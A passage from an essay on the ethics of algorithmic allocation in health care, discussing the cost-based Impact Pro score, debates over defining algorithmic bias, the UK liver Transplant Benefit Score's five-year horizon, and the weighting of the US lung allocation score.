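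In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) prohibited discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" in health programmes that receive federal money. The definition includes tools used for risk prediction. It also covers tools without software, such as a triage flowchart, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Hospitals and other providers had until May 2025 to comply, which included making reasonable efforts to identify the tools they used. By then, HHS had taken down several online compliance resources and reorganised, leaving its enforcement plans unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*.

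In October 2025, a federal court struck down other parts of the 2024 rule because they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the affected provisions, and HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination.

Another change in 2026 may matter more for software like Impact Pro. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a final rule in which HHS drops the disparate impact test under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that bars racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Under this test, a practice can count as discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if it treats everyone by the same rule. A score that leaves out race but still ranks sicker Black patients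 below healthier White ones is a typical case for the test, because an investigator would find no intent to discriminate and no use of race as an input.

### A false fact and a choice of values

The ranking relied on the factual premise that patients with equal needs cost about the same to treat. That premise was false, and the error disadvantaged Black patients in particular. Medical records were enough to show that the premise was false.

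Anyone who accepted the programme's declared aim of helping patients with complex health needs had a reason to object to ranking patients by cost. This includes a utilitarian who thinks the sickest patients will gain most, and a manager who has no view about justice but wants the software to do its job. It also includes a patient of any race who lives far from a clinic and rarely sees a doctor, because their costs, and so their score, will be too low for their level of illness. The comparison by race revealed the error and showed which patients it mostly affected. But the objection that the hospital meant to rank people by need and ranked them by cost does not depend on any theory of equality between groups. It meets the standard that Binns took from public reason, because the company could accept every step of the argument.

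Total cost was a poor target both for improving health and for saving money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice of cost reasonable, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, does not reduce spending overall, and works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital. A hospital that cared only about savings would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs, and the table suggests that this alone would raise the share of Black patients from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent.

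If a hospital puts savings before health, it relies on a value premise. Its patients should be able to find that out and dispute it, but labelling the column "risk" hides the choice from them.

Correcting the factual error still leaves the hospital to choose a target, and that choice depends on value premises about whom the programme should serve first. The researchers thought any of their three targets could be justified as a measure of likely benefit. Avoidable cost and chronic conditions are both far more defensible than total cost, but they produce groups that are 21.0 and 26.7 per cent Black respectively. A count of conditions gives each condition the same weight, so a patient with three mild ones can outrank a patient with one that is disabling. A model of avoidable cost favours people who will end up in an emergency department over people whose illness makes them miserable at home.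 The index the manufacturer tried needs a weight for health against cost.

### When the prediction is right

Some disputes about disparity would remain even with better records. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, describe a hypothetical case called Bank Loan, in which a bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority, B, than for the majority. The difference disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B fare worse on these measures because they face discrimination in schools, housing and work, so they are in fact less likely to repay. The bank's refusals widen the wealth gap between the groups.

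Unlike the hospital's software, the bank's software succeeds at its declared task. A critic who calls it biased has to say that using an accurate prediction can be wrong because injustice caused the facts it predicts, or because using it adds to inequality. Many people believe this, but Muralidharan and colleagues argue that these people should not impose that belief on others, even if it is true.

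Their argument starts from two senses of the word "biased". In the descriptive sense, an algorithm is biased if it is more accurate for one group than for another, which doesn't imply that anyone should change it. In public debate, people use the word to mean that something is wrong. It would be odd to call an algorithm objectionably biased and add that nobody need do anything about it. So people who call a system biased in public debate are making a moral demand on whoever runs it.

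Muralidharan and Schaefer hold that someone who has power over others, or is trying to exert it, may demand an action only if nobody could reasonably disagree that it is required. They had already defended this requirement for research ethics committees in *Institutional Review Boards and Public Justification*. They think a speaker who fails to meet it is pushing other people around. If the person addressed has made no mistake, the demand cannot be a reminder of something they should already have recognised.

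Two people reasonably disagree, on this account, if four conditions hold:

- their disagreement is rational given the evidence;
- it would persist even if both reasoned flawlessly;
- neither has better evidence than the other;
- both are adequately motivated by morality.

Muralidharan and colleagues answer the worry that no law could meet this high bar. They argue, for example, that even libertarians must accept some vaccine mandates, because an unvaccinated person in a lethal pandemic endangers others more than a drunk driver does.

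Finally, they argue that the usual definitions of algorithmic bias rest on two premises that people can reasonably dispute. One is that inequality is unjust in itself. Critics raise the levelling-down objection, that an egalitarian must see something good in making the better-off worse off even when nobody gains. Other theories of justice use different standards. Prioritarians give extra weight to helping the worst off, sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and libertarians ask only whether anyone used force, theft or fraud.

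The other disputed premise is that it is wrong to contribute to an unjust situation. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor Swift's success is partly due to society's prejudices about race, sexuality and looks, and each ticket she sells slightly worsens the resulting inequality. Perhaps the state should tax her more, but it is hard to believe that she does wrong by selling tickets. The bank may be in a similar position if the duty to end discrimination in schools and housing belongs to somebody else.

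### A definition of bias, and two awkward results

Muralidharan and colleagues propose their own definition. An algorithm is biased against a group if and only if:

- it is less accurate for that group than for others;
- its use violates distributive justice by the most permissive standard that is still reasonable;
- nobody could reasonably deny that its users brought about this violation by shirking their responsibilities.

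The first condition already excludes Bank Loan, at least if accuracy means accuracy about repayment. The paper illustrates the other two with software that detects a serious eye disease in diabetics. Trained staff find 90 per cent of cases in every group. The software finds 97 per cent in one ethnic group, M, and 100 per cent in everyone else, so it helps everyone but creates a gap between M and the rest. A strict egalitarian would forbid it, and a moderate one would allow it but require the developer to keep working on the gap. A sufficientarian can say that 97 per cent is good enough, so on this definition nobody may publicly call the software biased. If it found only 89 per cent of cases in M, using it on everyone would be wrong on every reasonable theory, because doctors would be giving members of M less than the accepted standard of care.

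In a harder version, members of M attend fewer screenings because of past and present discrimination. Before the software, 73 of every 1,000 referrals (7.3 per cent) are for members of M and 927 are for others. Afterwards the numbers would be about 79 and 1,030. More members of M get treatment, but their share of referrals falls to 7.1 per cent. Muralidharan and colleagues think that people can reasonably deny that a diagnostic tool, or the clinic that uses it, is responsible for the low attendance.

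It is unclear whether the definition counts the hospital software as biased, although nearly everyone regards it as a clear case of bias. The software's scores were about equally accurate for both races as predictions of cost, but much less accurate for Black patients as predictions of health. A critic must therefore decide what the software should have predicted before applying the first condition. If the declared aim settles this, the software was biased, but the manufacturer could have avoided this conclusion by declaring that its aim was to predict cost. A definition that takes the target as given will miss value premises built into the target.

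The second condition is doubtful too. Care management is an extra service, and patients left out still have their ordinary doctors, so a sufficientarian might conclude that they have enough. The paper suggests a possible answer when it discusses employers who exclude more of one group by using tests unrelated to the job. It suggests that even libertarians must object to such tests, because they are inefficient and breach the employer's duty to shareholders. A hospital that ranks need by cost makes a similar mistake. But this explanation makes the shareholders the victims, when the person with a grievance is surely the sicker patient who did not get a place.

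### Least demanding for whom?

Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that, in general, when reasonable people disagree about what someone must do in these public settings, the least demanding of the reasonable moral theories prevails. This is plausible for the eye software, because detecting the disease in one person does not stop doctors from detecting it in another. If the software does worse than staff for members of M, a clinic can use it only for everyone else without making anyone worse off.

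Because places were scarce in the simulation of the care programme, each sicker Black patient who came in displaced a healthier White one. Any ranking requires the patients below the cut-off to go without, so every ranking is demanding for someone. The rule gives a clear answer only if we count the hospital's cost of changing its software and ignore what patients lose if the software stays the same. That comes close to a presumption in favour of whatever ranking is already in use.

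A libertarian can defend this presumption for the bank, because the bank owns the money and demands nothing of anyone by refusing to lend it. The defence does not apply to a public agency that has already paid for a fixed number of places and must give them to someone. Muralidharan and colleagues partly recognise this. Libertarians regard most taxation for welfare as unjust, so they would object to any inequality in how the state distributes the proceeds. For public allocation, the paper therefore takes its standard from sufficientarians and classical liberals, who ask whether people still have a decent minimum.

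This works when there is enough for everyone to reach the minimum. But suppose two patients will die without a kidney and the hospital has only one. Whoever doesn't get it will fall below any decent minimum. If every shortfall is wrong, then so is every rule for allocating the kidney. Excusing unavoidable shortfalls makes every rule acceptable, so even the most permissive standard cannot help the hospital choose.

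Muralidharan and colleagues could answer that they offered a limit on accusations of bias, not a method of allocation. An agency may still change its target for any good reason, and they explicitly allow a chief executive to withdraw her own company's algorithm because she thinks it too biased. Read this way, the rule is consistent but restrains critics more than operators. By the paper's own reasoning, a hospital that imposes a ranking on patients is exercising power over them too, so it should have to justify the ranking to them if they must be able to justify their complaint to the hospital.

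### What egalitarians can say

An egalitarian can argue that accurate predictions don't make a bank's lending fair. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) discusses a lender that satisfies a common test of fairness by approving equal percentages of disabled and non-disabled applicants among those who would repay. But if employers discriminate against disabled people, fewer of them will be able to repay, and the test doesn't account for that. Kusner and Loftus suggest using a causal model of how discrimination affects income and repayment to estimate how people would have repaid without it.

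This treats repayment as a questionable target, as cost was in the hospital case. But when the hospital replaces cost with illness, it gets closer to what it wanted to know. A bank that lends according to how people would repay in a fairer society will still lose money in this one, and some borrowers will end up with debts they cannot pay. Somebody has to cover the losses, which is a good reason to direct the egalitarian demand at a legislature that can fund loan guarantees, but does not show that the demand is mistaken. If every bank follows the accurate prediction, members of B may never get the credit that would let them catch up, even though no single bank is responsible for the result.

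Egalitarians can also question how Muralidharan and colleagues decide which theories are reasonable. The researchers concede that neither the levelling-down objection nor their other argument against egalitarianism is decisive. They also exclude any libertarian who sees nothing wrong with rejecting Black applicants who are as qualified as White ones, because that view ignores the harm and disrespect involved. An egalitarian may think that more moderate libertarians are mistaken too. Nobody can observe what people would believe if they reasoned flawlessly, so whoever decides which views survive that test greatly influences the result. The researchers accept that their definition would become more egalitarian if someone showed the permissive theories to be unreasonable, but until then those theories set the standard.

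The requirement of public justification is disputed. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, apply it to state action, while Muralidharan and colleagues extend it to activists, and to someone who corners a technology executive in a restaurant. Protesters usually have much less power than the company they criticise, so a rule that silences them until every reasonable theory supports their protest will mostly protect the company. Garofalo, in *How to Not Go All-In on Public Justification*, notes that many philosophers find the requirement too demanding even for the state. These philosophers treat public justifiability as one reason in favour of a law, which other reasons can outweigh. Garofalo defends a position between this view and the strict requirement, on which there are also reasons to build the requirement into institutions.

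The requirement applies to New York's letter to UnitedHealth on any of these views, because the officials who sent it had the power to fine. They wrote that the software "significantly underestimates health needs for black patients", which the company could check against its own data and did. They also wrote, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, that this "compounds the already-unacceptable racial biases" that Black patients experience. This second charge assumes that an error is worse when it adds to an existing injustice. On the strict view, the regulators should have left it out unless every reasonable theory supports it, but on the weaker view that Garofalo describes, they could include it and give it some weight. The first charge was enough to justify changing what the software predicts, but a regulator would have only the second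 charge against the bank in Bank Loan.

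## The five-year horizon in the UK's liver transplant score

The American hospital ranked patients by cost because its software did not estimate how much the care programme would help each of them. In the UK, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of organ allocation, has since March 2018 ranked most adults who need a liver by a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates the extra survival each could expect from the particular liver on offer. The score counts only the next five years, so a patient who would gain thirty years of life gets no credit for those after the fifth.

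### Two survival curves

Under the old rules, the local transplant centre had first claim on a liver and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. NHS Blood and Transplant now offers livers nationally to named patients. According to its *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the score uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, type of disease, blood test results and the size of any tumour, and six about the donor. Two statistical models turn these into two curves for each patient, one showing the chance of being alive at each later date without a transplant and the other showing that chance with the offered liver.

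NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides that introduced the scheme to hospital staff, defines the score as the area between the curves over five years. If W(t) is the chance of surviving to time t on the waiting list and T(t) is the chance after a transplant,

score = ∫₀⁵ T(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ W(t) dt.

Each integral is the number of years, out of the next five, that the patient can expect to live.

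The agency also had to decide what counts as survival. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the methods paper for a 2021 revision of the score, treats removal from the list because of worsening health the same as death. After a transplant, survival ends when the patient dies or the new liver fails, so years lived with a second transplant do not count.

The waiting-list curve is harder to estimate, because most patients on the list get a transplant and nobody sees how long they would have lived without it. Under the old rules, those who got one were usually the sickest, so ignoring what would have happened to them makes waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to patients who stayed on the list but resembled those who got a transplant.

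The score ranks only some patients. When a liver reaches this stage of the process, a random draw sends it to the scored list 90 per cent of the time and otherwise to people with certain rarer conditions, whom the agency ranks by waiting time. Livers from donors who died when their circulation stopped go to transplant centres, which choose the recipients themselves.

### What the limit does

Suppose two patients match the same liver. The younger one would probably survive for several years without it, and the older one would not.

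| Years counted | Younger patient: without, with | Gain | Older patient: without, with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 | 4.0, 4.7 | 0.7 | 1.5, 4.2 | **2.7** |
| Next 10 | 6.2, 9.2 | 3.0 | 1.8, 7.6 | **5.8** |
| Whole life | 8, 40 | **32** | 2, 14 | 12 |

The older patient gets the liver under the five-year rule, but the younger patient would get it if the agency counted whole lives. All three rows describe the same two people with the same prospects, so the choice among the rows depends on a value premise.

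The limit in effect gives zero weight to every year after the fifth. Suppose each later year counted for a fraction d of an earlier one. The younger patient would then score 0.7 + 31.3d and the older one 2.7 + 9.3d, which are equal when d is 1/11. Anyone who thinks a later year matters at least a tenth as much as an earlier one would give this liver to the younger patient.

The five-year limit does much less harm to a young patient who is close to death. If the younger patient were expected to live only half a year without a transplant, they would score 4.2 and get the liver. If very ill young people rank low, the limit alone cannot explain it. The model must also be predicting that they will survive for a long time on the waiting list, which is a factual premise.

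### Who chose five years

In November 2013, the agency set up a working unit to find the rule that led to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. The unit compared four rules in a simulation based on 1,287 patients and 629 donors from 2013.

| Rule | Deaths, or removals because of worsening health | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 93 | 4,581 |
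| Need (shortest predicted survival without a transplant) | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility (longest predicted survival after one) | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit (largest difference between the two) | 48 | 5,262 |

The unit recommended the benefit rule in 2014, and the agency's Liver Advisory Group approved it in principle in May 2015, after scrutiny that included patient groups. The case for benefit over need was slim, because the two rules tied on deaths and benefit added only 75 patient-years, or 1.4 per cent.

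The simulation probably also counted survival only up to five years, since 5,262 patient-years among 1,287 patients is an average of only 4.1 each. If so, it could not have shown how much the limit disadvantages people who would live for decades after a transplant.

The unit and the advisory group were therefore responsible for the limit, but the slides explaining the score to staff give no reason for it. Five years was already a familiar yardstick in transplantation. The need rule in the simulation, for example, required a more than 50% chance of surviving that long. In a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities instead attribute the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, and object that it understates the benefit to younger people.

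### Thin data and later years

The agency's data on waiting patients became thin after two years, because by then most had received a transplant, died or left the list. Rather than shorten the horizon to two years, its statisticians built new waiting-list curves from published death rates for the 2021 revision and kept the limit at five. They could have extended the curves to ten years in the same way, with more uncertainty, so thin data is a poor statistical explanation for the five-year limit.

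Data on survival after a transplant were better. Someone who received a liver in 2006 could have been followed for eight years when the agency extracted its original data in 2014, and for 15 years by the time of the revision.

Uncertainty about the eighth year does not justify giving it no value. Leaving out later years has the same effect on the ranking as assuming that everyone would gain equally from them, but it is clear even without registry data that a 25-year-old usually has more years ahead than a 65-year-old. Better data might not help younger patients much, though, since the older patient in the example still ranks first when the score counts ten years.

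A better moral reason for a short horizon is that it helps identify, if crudely, the patients who cannot wait. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant at all, but a patient who misses this liver may get the next one. If the older patient receives this liver and the younger one receives another in six months, both may gain most of the years available to them. If the younger patient goes first, the older one may die waiting. Even a younger patient who cares about every later year could accept a short horizon for this reason.

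That argument fails if the same patient is repeatedly passed over, and waiting causes harms that the score leaves out. One patient in the charities' statement, aged 39 at transplant, waited over three years and became too ill to work in the second year. The charities want the agency to consider quality of life as well as survival.

People who agree on the medical facts can also disagree about age. Counting whole lives would put many young adults ahead of people in their sixties who are much closer to death, which some would see as abandoning the old. Others would reply that a person of 65 has already had forty more years than a person of 25.

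The agency's stated aims do not settle the question. NHS Blood and Transplant says on its public page, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, that the scheme should increase the life-years gained from transplanted livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. A five-year count is a poor measure of the first aim, much as cost was a poor measure of need in the American hospital, but it works better for the second. Where the aims conflict, the choice of horizon determines how much of one the agency gives up for the other, and patients could fairly ask the agency to publish its reason for choosing five years.

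### Evidence on age

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Before 2018, the gap between people aged 26 to 39 and those over 60 was about 40 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. We would expect the gap to widen if the new rule moved livers towards older patients. Longer waits don't show that the score is wrong, though, because it was never meant to rank patients by waiting time.

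Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) studied this shift in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* by modelling how a patient's age affects priority. They found that livers had moved from younger to older patients because the model predicts that benefit rises with age. Some older patients whose disease was too mild to meet the UK's minimum criteria for the list had a higher predicted benefit than many younger patients with severe disease. The five-year limit contributes to this, but the size of the effect also depends on how long the model predicts severely ill young people will live without a transplant.

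The same study found that short-term mortality on the waiting list fell after the change and that death rates became equal across ages. Someone who thinks patients of every age should face the same risk of dying on the list therefore has a reason to prefer the new scheme, even though it gives young people fewer livers.

When the Financial Times investigated the score in 2023, a liver specialist in Birmingham told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, also wrote that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant. They noted that one would expect a score based on years of life gained to favour the young. They had argued earlier that institutions should often refuse to base decisions about people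 on predictions, and they present the liver score as an example. But a rule based on need would also require predicting who will die soonest without a transplant.

The claim that young people cannot get priority is too strong if taken literally. In 2021 NHS Blood and Transplant simulated revised versions of the score on 1,194 patients from 2018–19. Its paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* compares the livers that patients received with those they would have received if each liver had gone to the top-ranked patient. The last column below shows the version the agency's experts recommended.

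| Age | Patients | Received a liver in practice | Received a liver in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 109 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 171 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 409 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 379 | 55% | 63% |

Young adults do receive livers in the simulation, but a patient in their sixties is twice as likely to get one as a patient in their forties. The specialist's claim concerned the sickest young patients, and these figures do not show whether they were the ones who missed out.

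The agency told the BBC that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. The agency had predicted 45 fewer deaths a year. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues tested the score on patients whose records were not used to build it.

The monitoring data are less striking than the simulation, which had predicted that deaths and removals would fall by about half. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10 to 11 per cent of adults who joined the non-emergency list in the years before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. In the years since, the figure has varied between 6 and 12 per cent, though the pandemic makes the comparison harder.

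The score also determines fewer transplants than its critics and defenders tend to suggest. UK surgeons performed 6,623 liver transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, but only 2,389 livers went to patients through the scored list. Many of the others went to emergency patients or children, were allocated through the transplant centres, or reached a patient by a faster route after being refused several times.

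### Liver cancer and the choice of a reference year

Patients with liver cancer made up 21 per cent of the patients in the 2021 simulations, but the score then in force would have ranked them first for only 5 per cent of livers. In practice they received 12 per cent.

Much of this depended on an obscure statistical choice, the reference year for new patients. The statisticians had to pick one because predicted survival on the list varied with the year a patient had joined it. In one pair of simulations, they changed only the reference year. Cancer patients ranked first for 15 livers when it was the earliest year and for 116 when it was the latest.

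The experts who oversaw the revision compared 14 simulations. They rejected versions that put cancer patients first for less than a tenth of livers, or for a larger share of livers than their share of the list. They recommended a version that put cancer patients first for 15 per cent of livers. In the simulations, it resulted in one fewer death or removal than the existing score (48 instead of 49), but 200 fewer patient-years (3,886 instead of 4,086).

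The revision would therefore lose 200 patient-years by the agency's own estimate. The experts had a factual reason for the revision, because they thought the old survival curves did not match clinical experience. But they also wanted each disease group's share of livers to be closer to its share of the waiting list. That is a value premise about proportional treatment, and it entered the score during what the agency described as an update of its estimates. The experts acknowledged that the revision would also mean fewer livers for younger patients, since cancer patients tend to be older.

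The agency updated the score in October 2022. The new model for patients without cancer gave a patient in hospital a predicted death rate on the waiting list 45 per cent lower than that of a similar patient at home, an odd result that the methods paper had published a year earlier. Lower predicted risk means a lower score, so being ill enough to be in hospital could count against a patient. One possible cause is that the sickest hospital patients had received transplants quickly, leaving too few deaths on the list for the statisticians' correction to work. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (March 2023), Attia, Rowe and colleagues called for more transparency about the score. In May 2023 the agency set the hospital factor to zero.

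### The 2025 review

The agency then reviewed the whole scheme. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the review would consult patients, the public and clinicians, then send its recommendations to the agency's medical director and senior managers. In September 2025 the agency presented draft recommendations to patients. PSC Support's *NLOS* response describes them in detail. The group represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease usually diagnosed in people in their twenties or thirties.

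The draft proposed a simpler score based on need, which would include quality of life and other clinical measures as well as the risk of death. It would no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. Patients could appeal against their priority, and they and their doctors would have a tool to calculate scores. PSC Support welcomed these changes, but complained that the existing scheme still lacked changes agreed more than five years earlier.

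Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-authored both critical studies by Attia and colleagues. At the start of 2026, the agency had not yet replaced the Transplant Benefit Score as the official rule.

The proposed change would not extend the horizon, because a score based on need gives no credit for any year after a transplant. The younger patient in the example would still rank below the older one. The change would help young people if the present model overestimates how long they can survive without a transplant, or if they gain points for quality of life. Results on the agency's original measure may worsen only slightly, since the need rule did almost as well as the benefit rule in the first simulation.

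Removing age as a predictor is harder to assess. If older patients die sooner on the list than younger ones with the same test results, a model without age will underestimate older patients' risk. An NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) working group on children's heart transplants believed that using age to allocate organs is lawful if there is a clinical justification. Using age to predict death could meet that condition, but a clinical finding cannot show how much the later years of a life should count.

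### A public formula whose effects are hard to see

Anyone can read the agency's slides and committee papers, so secrecy is not the main source of opacity here. The slides state the five-year limit, and a reader with two sets of survival estimates can work out its effect, as in the table above.

The effect of age inside the model is much harder to check. For patients without cancer, the original waiting-list model multiplied the predicted death rate by 0.85 for each year of age and by a second factor for each unit of age squared. The methods paper gives the second factor as 1.00, rounded to two decimal places. If the unrounded factor is 1.001, a patient of 60 has about a ninth of the predicted death rate of an otherwise identical patient of 30. If it is 1.002, the older patient's rate is about two-thirds higher. A reader of the table therefore cannot tell whether the model favours older or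 younger patients.

Even with exact figures, patients could not work out their rank, because it also depends on the donor and on everyone else on the list, whose records are private. In the earlier example of A, B and C, a losing applicant could check the result by redoing a short sum. In 2018, PSC Support told patients that the new score would take account of their age, time on the list and blood tests. A 30-year-old who read this could reasonably have assumed that being young would help.

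The agency's own experts needed 14 simulations to see how the choice of reference year affected cancer patients. The odd result for hospital patients, by contrast, was visible in a printed table, and the agency still put it into the score. Publishing a formula lets people find such faults, but someone with the right training has to look for them before the agency uses the formula to allocate livers.

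The review's proposed calculator would show patients how their score changes if they enter a different age or disease, but not how many people their age lose out across the country. Only the agency has the records to work that out, and it already runs the necessary simulations when it revises the score. Patients could judge the five-year horizon for themselves if the agency published those results by age and disease before each change, and included lifetime gains alongside five-year gains.

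## Published weights for donor lungs in the United States

The American score for donor lungs is a sum of points, and the maximum for each consideration is public. The UK's liver score is instead calculated from two survival models, so a patient cannot look up how much it favours urgency over outcome and dispute that number. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules for allocating organs, sets the points for lungs. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the OPTN.

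Until 2023, OPTN sorted lung candidates into categories, partly by distance from the donor, and worked through one category before starting the next. A candidate just outside a boundary ranked below everyone inside it, however ill. In a briefing paper for its Board, OPTN (2021) proposed removing these boundaries and ranking everyone by one composite score, called continuous distribution. Lungs were the first organ to switch, on 9 March 2023. A computer now calculates a new score for each candidate whenever lungs become available, and the candidate with the most points gets the first offer. According to HRSA, waiting time is used only to break ties.

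OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and the ones that replaced them in May 2026, as percentages of the available points.

| Component | What earns points | 2023 | Since 7 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant outcome | Long expected survival over the five years after one | 25 | 23.61 |
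| Biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors (a third each) | 15 | 14.17 |
| Patient access | Being under 18 (four-fifths) or having donated an organ while alive (one-fifth) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | Being close to the donor | 10 | 15 |

### From weights to a ranking

A weight is only the most points a candidate can get for a component. A rating scale turns facts about the candidate into a share of that maximum. Let *d* be the number of days, out of the next 365, that a statistical model expects the candidate to live without a transplant, and *s* the number of days, out of the 1,826 after a transplant, that it expects them to live with one. Then

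waiting-list points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

post-transplant points = 23.61 × s / 1,826.

These components have equal weights but convert expected survival into points very differently. A candidate expected to live for half of the five years after a transplant gets half the post-transplant points, or 11.8. A candidate expected to live for half of the next year without one gets only a sixth of the waiting-list points, or 3.9, because only candidates very close to death get most of those points. The constant 25 in the first formula is therefore as much a value premise as the formula's weight of 23.61.

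Most of the other scales are simpler. Candidates with blood type O get 4.72 points, type B 2.11, type A 0.29 and type AB none. Anyone who joined the list before turning 18 gets 18.89 points, and a past living donor gets 4.72.

Because the score combines all considerations into one total, a reader can calculate how much of one offsets another. Having joined the list as a child adds as many points as four more expected years of life after the transplant, and having donated a kidney adds as many as one more year.

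The same arithmetic shows how the treatment of distance changed in May 2026. Suppose candidate P's hospital is 100 nautical miles from the donor and candidate Q's is 800. P has blood type A and is expected to live 300 days of the next year without a transplant and 1,500 days of the next five years with one. Q has type O and is sicker, with 200 and 1,400 days. Both are adults who have never donated an organ, and for simplicity neither gets points for antibodies or height.

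| Points for | P, before | Q, before | P, since May 2026 | Q, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | 0.81 | 3.42 | 0.76 | 3.23 |
| Post-transplant outcome | 20.54 | 19.17 | 19.39 | 18.10 |
| Blood type | 0.30 | 5.00 | 0.29 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 8.84 | 7.69 | 13.20 | 6.75 |
| Total | 30.5 | **35.3** | **33.6** | 32.8 |

The lungs used to go to Q and now go to P. OPTN raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and replaced the rating scale with one that falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. With the new weight and the old scale, Q would still have won by almost four points. Before the changes, P's 700-mile advantage counted as much as 84 days of expected life after a transplant. The new weight alone would have raised that to 134 days, and the new weight and scale together raised it to 499.

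### How OPTN chose the weights

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights by having participants compare considerations two at a time and say how many times as much one matters as the other. OPTN's lung committee ran an exercise of this kind in 2020. Participants judge the considerations directly, whereas surveys about kidney patients often infer weights from choices between people.

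Suppose a participant thinks that urgency and outcome matter equally and that each matters twice as much as access. The participant's answers fill a grid in which each number is the importance of the row's factor divided by the importance of the column's factor.

| | Urgency | Outcome | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Access | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Multiplying the numbers in each row and taking the cube root gives 1.26, 1.26 and 0.63. Dividing each by their sum, 3.15, gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

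People's answers are rarely this consistent. If the participant says that urgency matters four times as much as access, while the other answers imply twice as much, the weights become 0.47, 0.38 and 0.15. Saaty measured such conflicts with the grid's largest eigenvalue, λ. For three considerations, λ equals 3 when the answers are consistent and exceeds 3 when they aren't. The consistency ratio is (λ − 3)/2 divided by 0.58, which is the average of (λ − 3)/2 for random answers. Here λ is 3.054 and the ratio is 0.05, below the usual limit of 0.1, so an analyst would accept the answers.

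Now suppose the participant says that urgency matters twice as much as outcome, outcome twice as much as access, and access twice as much as urgency. The method gives each a weight of one third. Someone who values all three equally would get the same weights, so only the ratio, now 0.43, shows that this participant has no coherent view.

The consistency ratio does not measure disagreement between people. If one participant says that urgency matters four times as much as outcome and another says the reverse, the standard way of pooling their answers (the geometric mean) gives urgency and outcome equal weight. The pooled grid is perfectly consistent, even though neither participant thinks the two matter equally. Participants also have to judge the importance of "urgency" in general, though its effect depends on the curve that an analyst later attaches to it.

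Besides this exercise, OPTN used several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers the weights that would explain a set of choices, according to Valapour, a specialist at the national transplant registry. These rounds gave biology a weight of 15 per cent and patient access 20 per cent, and the committee then asked for more analysis. The adopted score gives patient access 25 per cent.

The extra analysis came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2024), who wrote *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, include MIT researchers and staff of the contractor that then ran OPTN. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes their approach, which combines simulation, machine learning and optimisation. A simulator replays donors and candidates under a proposed set of weights and counts deaths, transplants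 and miles travelled. There are far too many possible weightings to simulate, so the researchers train a model on a sample of runs to predict the results of the rest. An optimiser then searches for the efficient frontier, the weightings under which no measured result can improve without another getting worse. A committee member can ask how low deaths on the waiting list could go if travel stayed below some limit, and see which weights would achieve it.

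*Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022) presents such a tool as a way for people without technical training to base value judgments on evidence about trade-offs. The tool improves on the pairwise questions because participants can react to deaths and miles instead of the word "urgency". It can also rule out a weighting that is worse on every count, whatever anyone's values, but it can't choose a point on the frontier. The frontier doesn't reflect results that the simulator doesn't measure, such as patients' quality of life while they wait.

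OPTN also asked for public comment before the Board voted in December 2021. The consultation document, Miller's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, covered the weights and the rating scales in separate chapters, so a reader could object to either.

### Results and two corrections

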